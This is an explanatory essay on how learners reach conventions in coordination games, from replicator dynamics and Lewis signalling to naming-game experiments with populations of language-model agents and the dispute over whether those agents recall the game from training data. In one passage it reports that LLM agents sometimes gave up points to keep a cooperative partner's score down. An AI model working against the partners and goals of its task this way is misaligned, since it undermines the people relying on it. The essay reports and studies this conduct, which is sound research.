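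Replicator dynamics began as a model of evolution. Agents in a large population meet at random, and the share playing an action grows in proportion to how far that action's payoff exceeds the population's average. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) explain in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* that the same equation also describes individual learning. Each agent keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these totals. Unlike the urn, this method requires the agent to know the payoffs of the actions it didn't choose.

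### The matching game under replicator dynamics

Let x be the share of the population that plays A. An agent playing A meets another A player with probability x, so A earns x on average and B earns 1 − x. The population's average payoff is x² + (1 − x)². The share playing A therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = x[x − x² − (1 − x)²] = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The share stops changing when any of the three factors is zero, which happens at x = 0, x = ½ and x = 1. It falls towards 0 if it starts below ½, where 2x − 1 is negative, and rises towards 1 if it starts above ½. The two ends are stable because a small deviation from either one shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−t). A population at exactly ½ stays there, but any small deviation grows at first roughly in proportion to e^(t/2).

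The equation has an exact solution. A share that starts at 0.55 is ½ + ½√(e^t/(99 + e^t)) after time t, and one that starts at 0.45 is ½ − ½√(e^t/(99 + e^t)).

| Time | Share playing A, starting at 0.45 | Share playing A, starting at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.798 |
| 6 | 0.052 | 0.948 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

Two populations that differ by only ten percentage points at the start end up choosing opposite actions. Both change slowly at first, because neither action has much advantage when the population is almost evenly split. A population that starts at 50.1% A takes about 14 units of time to reach 95% A, while one that starts at 55% takes about 6. Someone who stopped watching early could easily mistake the slow start for a lasting mixture of the two actions.

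Let x and y be the probabilities that two individual learners play A. The first agent's probability changes at the rate x(1 − x)(2y − 1), and the second's at y(1 − y)(2x − 1). Both agents end up playing A if x + y starts above 1, and B if it starts below 1. For example, if one agent starts by playing A with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4, both end up playing A. If x + y is exactly 1, as with 0.7 and 0.3, both probabilities drift towards 0.5, but the slightest disturbance sends both agents to A or both to B.

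The urn follows the same equation on average. Suppose the agent's urn holds N balls, a share x of them marked A, and its partner plays A with probability y. With probability xy the agents match on A, which raises x by (1 − x)/(N + 1). With probability (1 − x)(1 − y) they match on B, which lowers x by x/(N + 1). The expected change is x(1 − x)(2y − 1)/(N + 1), which is the replicator equation with a step that shrinks as the urn fills. But the early draws are random, so urn learners that start with equal numbers of A and B balls can still end on either action.

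### Where learners converge and where they don't

The matching game is a potential game. In such games, one can assign a number to every combination of actions so that whenever an agent gains by changing its own action, the number rises by the same amount. When all agents receive the same payoff, that payoff can serve as the number. Agents that take turns improving their own payoffs can't return to an earlier combination of actions, because each improvement raises the number. Abbadi and colleagues cite earlier proofs that many learning processes converge to Nash equilibria in potential games for this reason.

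A Nash equilibrium can have every agent choosing at random, but such an equilibrium is not asymptotically stable under replicator dynamics and a wide family of related rules. (An outcome is asymptotically stable if learners that start near it stay near it and converge to it.) Under these rules, a single point is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. A two-action coordination game has two strict equilibria, one for each match, so only these points attract all nearby learners.

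Abbadi and colleagues extend this to weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of individual improvements leads from every combination of actions to a pure equilibrium, one where no agent randomises. If no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions, the smallest attractors in such a game are exactly the strict equilibria. They also cite Johnston and colleagues, who studied games with many players and few actions each. Among such games that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are weakly acyclic approaches 100% exponentially fast as players are added. This is encouraging for large groups of agents, but it concerns games that are typical in a mathematical sense, and the games people build for software agents may not be.

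All these proofs assume learners that adjust continuously, respond to expected payoffs without noise and know what every action would have earned. The Q-learners described earlier see only their own rewards, and the language models remember only a few rounds. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that these learners will succeed at matching games, but their success is experimental evidence that the conclusion also holds under weaker assumptions.

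The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found the best-known failure, a game with three actions in which fictitious play needn't converge. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays B | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row plays C | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Row plays A and Column plays B. Column can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by moving to C. Row then earns only 1 and does better by moving to B, after which Column prefers A, Row prefers C, Column prefers B, and Row prefers A again. These six moves return them to where they started. In fictitious play, each agent responds to the other's whole history of actions. As that history grows, it takes more rounds to change an agent's choice, so the agents stay longer at each step and the frequencies of their actions never settle.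 The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose each action with equal probability.

In Shapley's game, both players want to avoid matching, but every mismatch favours one of them, and the other always has a reason to switch actions. A matching game doesn't lead to this repeated switching, because when one agent switches to match its partner, both gain and neither has a reason to switch again.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove a broader negative result in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. This restriction is natural for agents that learn separately, because an agent seldom knows what its partners want. They show that no uncoupled process of the kind they study, in which strategies change continuously and without randomness, is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium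 in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. Their later paper, *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), studies uncoupled processes that involve chance.

The theorem means that every such learning process fails in some game, but a process can still succeed in every coordination game. Under the replicator equation, which is uncoupled, a population that starts with any mix except an exactly even split ends up matching. The restriction also matters very little when agents share the same payoffs, because an agent that responds to its own rewards is then also responding to its partner's, even if it has no information about them.

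### Sets of outcomes that learners don't leave

Learners that never settle on one combination of actions may still settle into a set of combinations. In Shapley's game, for example, they might keep moving among the six combinations in which their actions don't match. To find such sets, Abbadi and colleagues start with a preference graph, which has a point for each combination and an arrow from one to another wherever a single agent could make the switch without loss. A set is closed under better replies if no arrow leads out of it.

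Abbadi and colleagues prove that the combinations of pure actions in any asymptotically stable set must be closed in this sense, except perhaps for arrows along which the agent neither gains nor loses. The reverse holds when the set comes from restricting which actions each agent may use, and one can then predict stable behaviour from the order of agents' preferences without knowing the size of their payoffs. In general the reverse fails, which they prove with a game of three agents and two actions each. Seven of the eight combinations form a closed set. If the third agent keeps to one action while the other two mix evenly, it does better on average by switching to its other action. But because the other two are still mixing, its switch sometimes produces the eighth combination, and the group drifts out of the set even though no single arrow leads out of it.

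What restores the prediction is a condition on the payoffs themselves. Take a combination β inside the set H and a combination α outside it. For each agent, calculate what it would gain by switching alone from its action in β to its action in α, and add up these gains:

Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)]

Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff, αᵢ is its action in α, and β₋ᵢ is the actions of all the other agents in β. In the slides for their paper, Abbadi and colleagues call H leakless if this sum is zero or negative for every β inside and every α outside, and strictly leakless if it is always negative. In the paper itself, they call the same property "resilient to aggregate deviations".

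If H is strictly leakless, the mixed strategies that produce only combinations in H form an asymptotically stable set. If H is merely leakless, this set is still asymptotically stable under replicator dynamics as long as H is also closed under better replies. The sum of the gains matters because, under replicator dynamics, the probability that the agents play α changes at a rate proportional to this sum, averaged over what they currently play. When the sum is negative throughout H, agents close to H play every outside combination less and less.

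For a match on A in the 1-or-0 game, the sum is −1 towards either mismatch and −2 towards a match on B. A match is therefore strictly leakless, as is every strict equilibrium treated as a one-member set. In Shapley's game, the sum from (A, B) is −1 towards (A, A) and −2 towards (B, B). It is 0 towards (C, C), because Row would lose 1 by moving to C and Column would gain 1. By symmetry, the six combinations without a match are leakless but not strictly so. This set of combinations is also closed, so learners under replicator dynamics converge to it if they start close enough. The learners then avoid matching but keep changing which mismatch they play.

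Leaklessness is sufficient for stability but not necessary, as Abbadi and colleagues show with a stable set in which one of the sums is +2. They also show that a computer can check the condition in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. However, the table grows exponentially with the number of agents, and twenty agents with two actions each already have more than a million combinations. In practice the test suits small games, or large ones with enough symmetry to shrink the table. The work also matters for reward design, because two sets of rewards can rank all outcomes in the same order and still lead learners to very different long-run behaviour.

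### Settling on a poor code

Lewis used signalling games to explain how words could acquire meanings without prior agreement. The sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn a reward if the receiver chooses it. The signals mean nothing at first. If the sender comes to use a different signal for each state, and the receiver always responds with the correct act, they have what Lewis called a signalling system. With three states and three signals there are six of these, all equally good, so choosing one is a coordination problem.

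Urns can also describe how a sender and a receiver learn. The sender has an urn for each state, with a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with a ball for each act. After a success, each player adds a copy of the ball it drew. Mathematicians have proved that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, players who learn this way always reach a signalling system.

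Separate learners sometimes fail to settle on a signalling system when the game has three states. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the three-state game 1,000 times for a million rounds each, and 9.6% of runs did not approach a signalling system. Players in those runs succeeded in about two-thirds of rounds, twice the rate expected from guessing.

They had reached a partial pooling equilibrium, in which some states share a signal while the signals still carry some information. In one of Barrett's runs, the players ended up with the following code:

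| State | Signal the sender uses | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (56%) or 2 (44%) | Act A |
| B | 1 | Act B (62%) or act C (38%) |
| C | 1 | Act B (62%) or act C (38%) |

The players waste a signal by using two for state A, which leaves only one for B and C together. They always succeed in state A and succeed 62% and 38% of the time in the other two states, so overall they succeed in two rounds out of three.

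Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. When the receiver sees signal 1, states B and C are equally likely, so acts B and C are each right half the time. In state C, the sender could try signal 2, but the receiver would respond with act A and both would earn nothing. To improve the code, they would both have to change, with the sender using signal 2 for C and the receiver answering it with act C.

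The agents could escape this pattern through individual changes alone. If the sender stopped using signal 2 in state A, the receiver would lose nothing by changing its answer to that signal. If it happened to switch to act C, the sender would then have a reason to use signal 2 in state C. But signals 0 and 2 earn the same reward in state A, so the urn doesn't tend to eliminate either. As long as the sender uses both, the receiver keeps earning rewards for answering both with act A.

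This is a potential game because the players have identical interests. The failure is consistent with the convergence results, which guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, and partial pooling is one. The stronger result about strict equilibria does not apply, because it assumes that no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions, and the players here often are.

Running the learners for longer reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them. In Barrett's four-state game, the failure rate fell from 95% after a thousand rounds to 32% after ten thousand and 22% after a million. It was still 19% in a smaller set of runs that lasted a hundred million rounds. With eight states, 59% of million-round runs failed.

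Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) prove in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that some players stay stuck forever without reaching the best code, which simulations can't show. The players' expected success still rises on average and converges, whatever the number of states and signals. The code they converge to can use several signals for one state and a single signal for several others. Every such code has a positive probability of being the final one, provided that no state with several signals shares any of them with another state.

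How often players get stuck depends heavily on the number of signals and on how likely each state is. Barrett found that one spare signal cut the failure rate in the three-state game from 12% to 1.5% in sets of 200 runs, and with two spare signals there were no failures. But when one state occurred 80% of the time and the others 10% each, none of 100 runs reached a signalling system. In 37 of those runs, the players ended with a success rate of 80%, which the receiver could have earned by ignoring the signals and always choosing the act for the common state.

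Removing a ball after each failure can help players forget a bad code. In the four-state game, this raised the share of successful runs from 78% to 99%. But removing two balls for each failure, while still adding one for each success, lowered the share to 76%, and in the eight-state game removing even one ball did worse than removing none. *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, by Shearer, avoids the need to tune the punishment by using a different reinforcement rule, in which a learner considers its options through a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. The paper proves that this rule always leads to an optimal code, for any number of states and any probabilities. Partial pooling therefore depends on both the game and the learning rule, and a designer who controls the learning rule can avoid it.

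Senders and receivers with different interests may not settle at all. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies learning algorithms in a game with no stable outcome, where the sender wants the receiver to take a higher action than the receiver would choose with full information. In simulations, the sender typically learned to send a single signal for all states above some threshold, while its signals for lower states almost fully revealed the state but kept changing.

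### Learners that form beliefs about each other

An agent using fictitious play assumes that its partner chooses moves with fixed probabilities, and an agent using the urn rule ignores its partner. A more sophisticated agent could consider many strategies its partner might be using, including ones that react to the agent's own moves, and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it plays.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider agents that each know their own payoffs, hold beliefs about their partner's strategy for the whole infinitely repeated game, and play a best reply to those beliefs. They assume that the beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy its partner is actually using. Under this condition, they prove that the agents will eventually predict future play accurately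 and that their behaviour will approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

An example shows why a grain of truth is enough for prediction. Suppose an agent gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that its partner always plays A and a 99% chance to the partner tossing a coin. Each time the partner plays A, the odds in favour of "always A" double. After seven rounds of A, that hypothesis is slightly more likely than not, and after fourteen its probability is above 99%. If its initial probability had been zero, it would have stayed at zero however many times the partner played A.

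Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a match. If two agents choose by coin toss in every round, and each correctly believes this of the other, they satisfy the theorem and are in equilibrium, but they fail to match in half of all rounds.

The economist John Nachbar raised the more serious objection, which concerns the grain of truth itself. Each agent must give some probability in advance to the strategy the other will actually play. Because that strategy is the other agent's best reply to its own beliefs, the two agents' beliefs must be compatible before the first round, and the theorem doesn't explain how they would become so. Nachbar showed that in many repeated games this requirement conflicts with open-mindedness. If agents consider a sufficiently varied range of strategies and can learn to predict any of them, their best replies fall outside the range their partners considered.

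Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, attribute the difficulty to the infinite horizon. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, the corresponding condition does little more than ensure that agents can apply Bayes' rule. In an infinite game, it also covers events that nobody could observe in any finite time. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012), which builds on Nachbar's work, describes very simple games in which players don't know each other's payoffs. These players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

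The two fictitious players who break ties in opposite ways are a simple example of agents whose beliefs rule out their partner's actual behavior. Each one's partner alternates between A and B, which any onlooker would notice within a few rounds. But each agent considers only partners that choose with fixed probabilities, so it never discovers the alternation.

Agents in a matching game can coordinate even when Kalai and Lehrer's grain-of-truth condition fails. Suppose that two agents using fictitious play break ties at random and happen to match on A. From then on, both always play A. If each agent initially considered every fixed probability of its partner playing A equally likely, it gave zero probability to the exact hypothesis that its partner always plays A, so the condition fails. Even so, after n rounds of A, each agent expects another A with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92%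 after ten rounds and 99% after a hundred. Much worse predictions would also be enough, because an agent only needs to know whether its partner will choose A more than half the time, and these agents predict that correctly after one match.

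## Conventions in groups of language models, and whether they are formed or recalled

Two agents that have matched on a name have no reason to change it as long as they keep meeting each other. But in the naming game, partners change at random, so an agent that has just matched on F may next meet one that has just matched on J. Populations still usually end up with a single name, even though no agent gains anything from group-wide agreement.

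*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classical rules of the Naming Game. Each agent keeps an inventory of words, which starts empty. At every step, a speaker and a listener are chosen at random. The speaker says a random word from its inventory, or invents one if it has none. If the listener knows the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its inventory.

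Suppose the speaker holds F and J and the listener holds only J. If the speaker says F, the listener adds F to its inventory. If the speaker says J, both agents keep only J. Agents collect many words at first, then their inventories start to overlap, and finally one word quickly replaces the rest. The number of interactions this takes grows as N^(3/2) for N agents, so a population four times as large needs eight times as many interactions, or twice as many per agent.

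### The game with language models

Ashery and colleagues replaced these rules with a language model. In their standard set-up, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and the two agents in each pair simultaneously named a letter from a pool of ten. The payoffs were the same as in the F/J game, and agents remembered their last five interactions. The prompt described a 100-round game between two players and asked what Player 1 should pick. It didn't mention a population or a change of partner. The letters appeared in a new random order for each agent at each interaction, so agents couldn't match by always picking the first letter listed.

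The experiment used four models: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Populations of every model reached consensus, and all but those of Llama 2 did so by round 15. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* counts one round of this game as N pairwise interactions, so 15 rounds among 24 agents would be 360 interactions, or about 30 for each agent. In a typical run, several letters were about equally popular for a while and then one quickly took over, much as in simulations of the classical game. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did Llama 3 populations choosing from all 26 letters of the alphabet.

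To check that the models understood the prompt, Ashery and colleagues quizzed them about the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%. But the agents often treated their partner as an opponent, and sometimes accepted a loss to keep the partner's total down. An agent that does this lacks part of the preference in Lewis's definition, because it doesn't want its partner to conform.

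### Preferences that appear after a few rounds

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. If the letters were interchangeable, each should have won about equally often. Sometimes the agents' individual preferences were the obvious reason. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their populations always settled on A, which single agents without any history already strongly preferred. But populations of Claude or Llama 2 agents favoured certain letters in a pool of ten without A, even though single agents running those models had no significant preference.

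Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller game with only the letters Q and M. The table also includes results from their experiment with committed agents, which always pick the same letter whatever the others do.

| Model | Agents with no history that pick M | Runs that end on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
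| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the percentages differs significantly from 50%. Llama 3 agents leaned very slightly towards Q, but all 40 of their populations settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The evidence for it is strong in the three Llama models but weak in Claude, whose populations split 26 to 14. A fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on which names the agents choose between. Llama 3 populations always preferred X to Y and Alice to Bob, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which is well within the range of chance.

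Llama 3.1's bias comes from how it responds to mixed records. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M picks M next 84.8% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the letters swapped in its record would pick Q equally often, but it does so only 45.1% of the time.

Such differences add up over a population. Suppose that two Llama 3.1 agents meet, one of which has matched once on Q and the other once on M. They play those letters again and mismatch. According to the published probabilities, the agent that played Q will switch to M next time with probability 0.936, and the agent that played M will play it again with probability 0.159. Each mismatch of this kind therefore raises the expected number of M players in the pair from 1 to 1.095.

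This suggests that "collective bias" is a slightly misleading name. The bias affects the outcome only when agents interact, but a researcher can find it in a single agent by giving it an invented record of past rounds. A test with an empty record will miss it. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which studies a naming game on small networks, reports that over 2,000 prompts without memory, the model chose almost uniformly among ten letters. That makes a shared preference for an opening letter unlikely, but Llama 3.1 passed a similar test on Q and M and still always ended on M. Later work by the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026), found that interaction can also amplify or override the preferences of single agents.

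The bias doesn't seem to come from instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Ashery and colleagues tested an untuned version of Llama 3.1 on two random strings of characters. It picked one of them 50.6% of the time with no history, and 63% of the time on average after one round of history. Success had very little effect on the untuned model's choices. After a match on the string it chose less often, it repeated that string only 46.6% of the time, whereas the tuned model repeated a letter that had produced a match at least 99% of the time. The two tests used different names, so the comparison is rough, but tuning may contribute more to the habit of keeping a successful name than to the bias.

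### Overturning an established name

In the experiment with committed agents, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then introduced agents that always picked the other. They counted the old convention as overturned when 95% of the last 3N interactions were matches on the new letter. With too few committed agents, the population settled into a mixture of the two letters.

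The number of committed agents needed ranged from one in 48 to 16 in 24, which is a majority. Llama 3's low figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because its populations were twice as large and its agents remembered three interactions instead of five. The other models had a limit of 30 rounds, so smaller groups might have succeeded with more time.

With five committed agents in a population of 24, each uncommitted agent meets one of them in only 5 of 23 interactions, or 22%, well short of the half at which switching becomes the better choice. Claude populations switched anyway, probably in part because of the agents' short memory. At a rate of 22%, about 7% of the uncommitted agents at any time will have met committed agents in at least three of their last five interactions, and if they switch, they cause further mismatches for others. Llama 2 agents, by contrast, switched too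 late. They gave up M only when 16 agents were committed to Q, so 70% of an uncommitted agent's partners were playing Q from the start.

The Llama 3.1 population switched from Q to M without any committed agents, even though all agents began with only successful rounds on Q in memory. Everyone playing Q is a strict equilibrium, so an agent would earn less by switching alone. But even after two successes on Q, the model picked M about 1% of the time, and its bias may have turned these occasional deviations into a general switch.

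### The data-leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg argue that these results may not show conventions emerging. They object first that the simulation code contains the classical inventory rule, under which agents that match keep only the matched word. That rule alone would make successful matches repeat, whatever the language model contributed.

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage, meaning that the models had already read about such games in training. To show that models recognise the game, they questioned fourteen models ten times each. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and they checked the results by hand. Most models could name the type of game and the best move after a success, but they were less reliable at predicting how play would converge. Reasoning and recall could therefore produce identical data. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that unusual symbols would disguise the game,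 because the models could still recognise its structure. They would prefer a completely new game, but admit that it would be hard to invent one that is also worth studying.

They also mention that economics students are more likely than other people to reach equilibrium in coordination games, which they regard as a human form of data leakage. This comparison weakens their case, because an economist who has read that matching is rewarded can still take part in a convention, as long as she would switch to J if the others did. So agents can recall a general strategy, such as repeating what works, and still have a convention, but not if they recall a particular outcome, such as everyone ending on M, because they would then pick M regardless of their partners.

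The original researchers responded in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defend the inventory rule as a standard part of the naming game, which doesn't really answer the objection. Their own results answer it better, because a Llama 3.1 population that agreed on Q could never have produced M if the code had prevented agents from using any word except the last one matched. The rule therefore can't have dictated the agents' choices, at least in that experiment.

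Barrie and Törnberg are still right that agents repeat what succeeds, because the models nearly always keep a winning letter. But this doesn't make agreement across a population trivial. Suppose that all agents keep their letter after a match and take their partner's letter after a mismatch, which is close to what Llama 3.1 does after one round. When an agent playing F meets an agent playing J, they swap letters, so the number of agents on each letter never changes, and a population that starts with 12 agents on F and 12 on J stays evenly divided.

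Flint Ashery and colleagues make a similar argument about the advice the models gave. When questioned, GPT-4.1 said that rational players would stick with their first successful choice. If every agent did so, pairs that had matched on different letters would never agree, and the population would stay split. Consensus depends on how the models respond to records that contain both successes and failures, and Barrie and Törnberg's questions didn't cover this. The argument counts against the idea that the models simply carried out the strategy they described.

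For the reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues also ran a new test, asking eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. Most of the literature on the naming game is about populations, so the models were probably not drawing on it. The answers also show that these agents would fail Lewis's requirement of common knowledge, because each agent treats its last five partners as one person and doesn't know that there is a population to have a convention.

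The success of the committed agents is good evidence against recall of a fixed outcome, since a population bound to end on M would have ignored them. It's weaker evidence against recall of a strategy. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents following the standard advice would have kept the established letter, but that advice is also to match one's partner, so agents that had learned it from a textbook could also switch after a few failures.

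Llama 3.1's unprompted move from Q to M is harder to explain by recall, because no textbook contains advice to abandon a letter that is working for everyone. The move is just as hard to reconcile with a conditional preference, because the agents had seen only partners that picked Q. This result favours a third explanation, in which the model's biased responses drive the population towards M.

Barrie and Törnberg's conclusion therefore holds for strategies but not for outcomes. These experiments can't show whether an agent works out from its payoffs that it should match or remembers this advice. They do show that the letter a population settles on depends on its interactions, and that the agents aren't all reciting the same answer.

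### Agreement without a reward

Copying is a simpler explanation for consensus than reasoning or recall. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) ran a naming game with GPT-4o agents that received no reward for matching. Populations of 24 agents choosing among three labels still reached consensus, and different runs ended on different labels.

Tanaka explains this with a model in which every agent has a probability for each label. A speaker draws one label from its probabilities, and the listener moves part of the way towards what it hears:

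x ← (1 − α)x + αy

Here x is the listener's set of probabilities, y is the message, and α is the rate at which the listener adapts. Suppose every agent gives F and J equal probability and α is 0.2. If a speaker says F, the listener's probability of F rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The listener is now more likely to say F to another agent, which will treat that as further evidence. If agents could send their full probabilities instead of one word, the listener would hear "50% F, 50% J" and wouldn't change, and the population would remain undecided. Consensus starts because a speaker has to choose a word, and the listener can't tell an arbitrary choice from a real preference.

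To measure progress towards consensus, Tanaka averages the probabilities over the population, squares them and adds them up. The total U is 1/K when the population is evenly divided among K labels, and 1 when everyone agrees on one. Starting from an even division, a single interaction among N agents raises U on average by

(α²/N²)(1 − 1/K)

The increase is always positive, so an even division can't last. But the increase is tiny for a cautious listener, about 0.00003 with 24 agents, two labels and α at 0.2. Tanaka's approximation puts the typical time to consensus at N²/α² interactions, or 14,400 in this case. Agents that adopt the last word they hear have an α of 1 and need about 576 interactions, or 24 rounds. This is not far from the 15 rounds that Ashery and colleagues observed, although both agents could adapt in their version and only the listener adapts in Tanaka's.

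Tanaka's agents gained nothing by matching, so their agreement is only an imitated regularity. Ashery and colleagues did offer a reward for matching, but copying alone could have produced consensus at a broadly similar speed, so their populations' agreement is not evidence that the agents were trying to earn points. To show that, one would have to change the payoffs and see whether the agents' behaviour changed.

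### SILICA and the order of the names

The dispute was mostly theoretical until *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, a set of five games for testing populations of language models. SILICA compares the models' behaviour with published human results, and varies the wording of the instructions and the payoffs. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

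His naming game also used 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. He counted a convention as formed once at least 95% of the last 50 interactions were matches, and stopped each run after 3,000 interactions. Eight of the twelve models formed a convention in every run, and Phi-3 and Mistral did in 90% of runs. Qwen1.5-7B never formed one, and neither did Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller relative of the model in the earlier experiments.

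Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest the rule could detect one. Bin Tareaf had complete records for five of these, and in all five, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Agents that picked at random would match one time in ten. The agents showed no sign of adjusting to each other, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were recalling a convention, not forming one.

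A check of the transcripts suggested another explanation, because every agent had seen the names in the same order and the program replaced any answer it couldn't read with the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order and made the replacement random. Seven of the eight models he retested still converged in every run. According to his summary, they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, though he reports elsewhere that one of them, the reasoning model R1-Distill, took no longer than before. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in two runs out of three and took 14 to 24 times as long.

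Because Ashery and colleagues shuffled their letters from the start, only the shuffled version in SILICA is comparable to their experiment, and the instant agreement in the unshuffled version doesn't count against it.

Bin Tareaf now concludes that the agents do negotiate and that the fixed order had hidden it. This seems to overstate how much they negotiate. After the change, the five models that had agreed instantly needed between 75 and 129 interactions to reach agreement, defined as at most two mismatches in the last 50 interactions. Nearly all the failures in the fastest model therefore occurred in the first 25 interactions, by which time an average agent had played about two rounds. In the slowest, they occurred in the first 79, or between six and seven rounds per agent. All five models also settled on the same name as before. The agents seem to have started with a shared prior in favour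 of that name, and only a few needed to switch to it.

Bin Tareaf also reports that the models were between 2 and 28 times faster than the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions in his simulations. That comparison may be unreliable because the 2,076 figure looks surprisingly high. In the earlier study by Ashery and colleagues, simulations of the classical game with the same numbers of agents and names closely followed populations that agreed within about 360 interactions. A slow baseline would exaggerate the speed of the language models.

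The shared prior didn't make every model's conventions robust. Each agent's prompt included a persona, a short description of the character it was to play. When Bin Tareaf laid out the same persona as a table instead of a sentence, Phi-3 went from forming conventions in 90% of runs to forming none. The layout contained no information about the game or the partner, so an agent following a conditional preference would have ignored it. Changing the persona's content had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which went from never forming a convention to always forming one when its persona was self-interested. Still, convention formation was the most robust of SILICA's findings. In seven models, it persisted through at least 80% of the layout changes and at least 80% of the content changes.

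SILICA also included committed agents, whose share of the population ranged from 10% to 40%. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models. Two switched to the new name at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%. These figures are the smallest tested shares that succeeded in at least half of the runs, so the true thresholds could be somewhat lower. Gemma-2 and Mistral didn't switch at any share he tested. The human experiments he uses for comparison found thresholds between 21% and 25%. In one run of Qwen3-32B, six committed agents converted the other 18 within 162 interactions. In the transcript, the committed agents never changed their name, and each mismatch gave their partner an occasion to switch.

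Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they recognised each experiment from its instructions. Their answers didn't predict any of the behaviour he measured. For the leakage argument, this means that Barrie and Törnberg's demonstration that models recognise the game doesn't establish that recognition guides their choices.

### Reversing the payoffs

Bin Tareaf tested whether agents match because it earns them points, using a version of the naming game that rewards mismatches. Agents that respond to the rewards should fail to form a convention in this version, because any agent that expects the others to pick A scores higher by picking one of the other nine names.

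Bin Tareaf says only that the finding "is not reversed" in this version, which probably means that populations still converged, but his main text gives no matching rates. He takes this as evidence that the finding is robust, but it should count as evidence against these being conventions. Agents that still agree when agreement loses them points aren't solving a coordination problem, and a shared prior or simple copying would explain their behaviour better. Without the rates for each model, it's impossible to say how many of the ten behave this way.

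The results for bargaining are more detailed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any positive offer. People often reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40. Offers of 33 and 37 distinguish recall from calculation, because a responder that has memorised the human threshold will accept them and one that compares them with 40 will reject them. Recall and calculation lead to the same response to most other offers, such as rejecting 20 and accepting 50.

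When Bin Tareaf gave the models a fixed series of offers, only R1-Distill set its threshold correctly. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B raised their thresholds by the wrong amount, while Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral lowered theirs. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as if it had memorised the human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40, which suggests that it wasn't responding to the payoffs.

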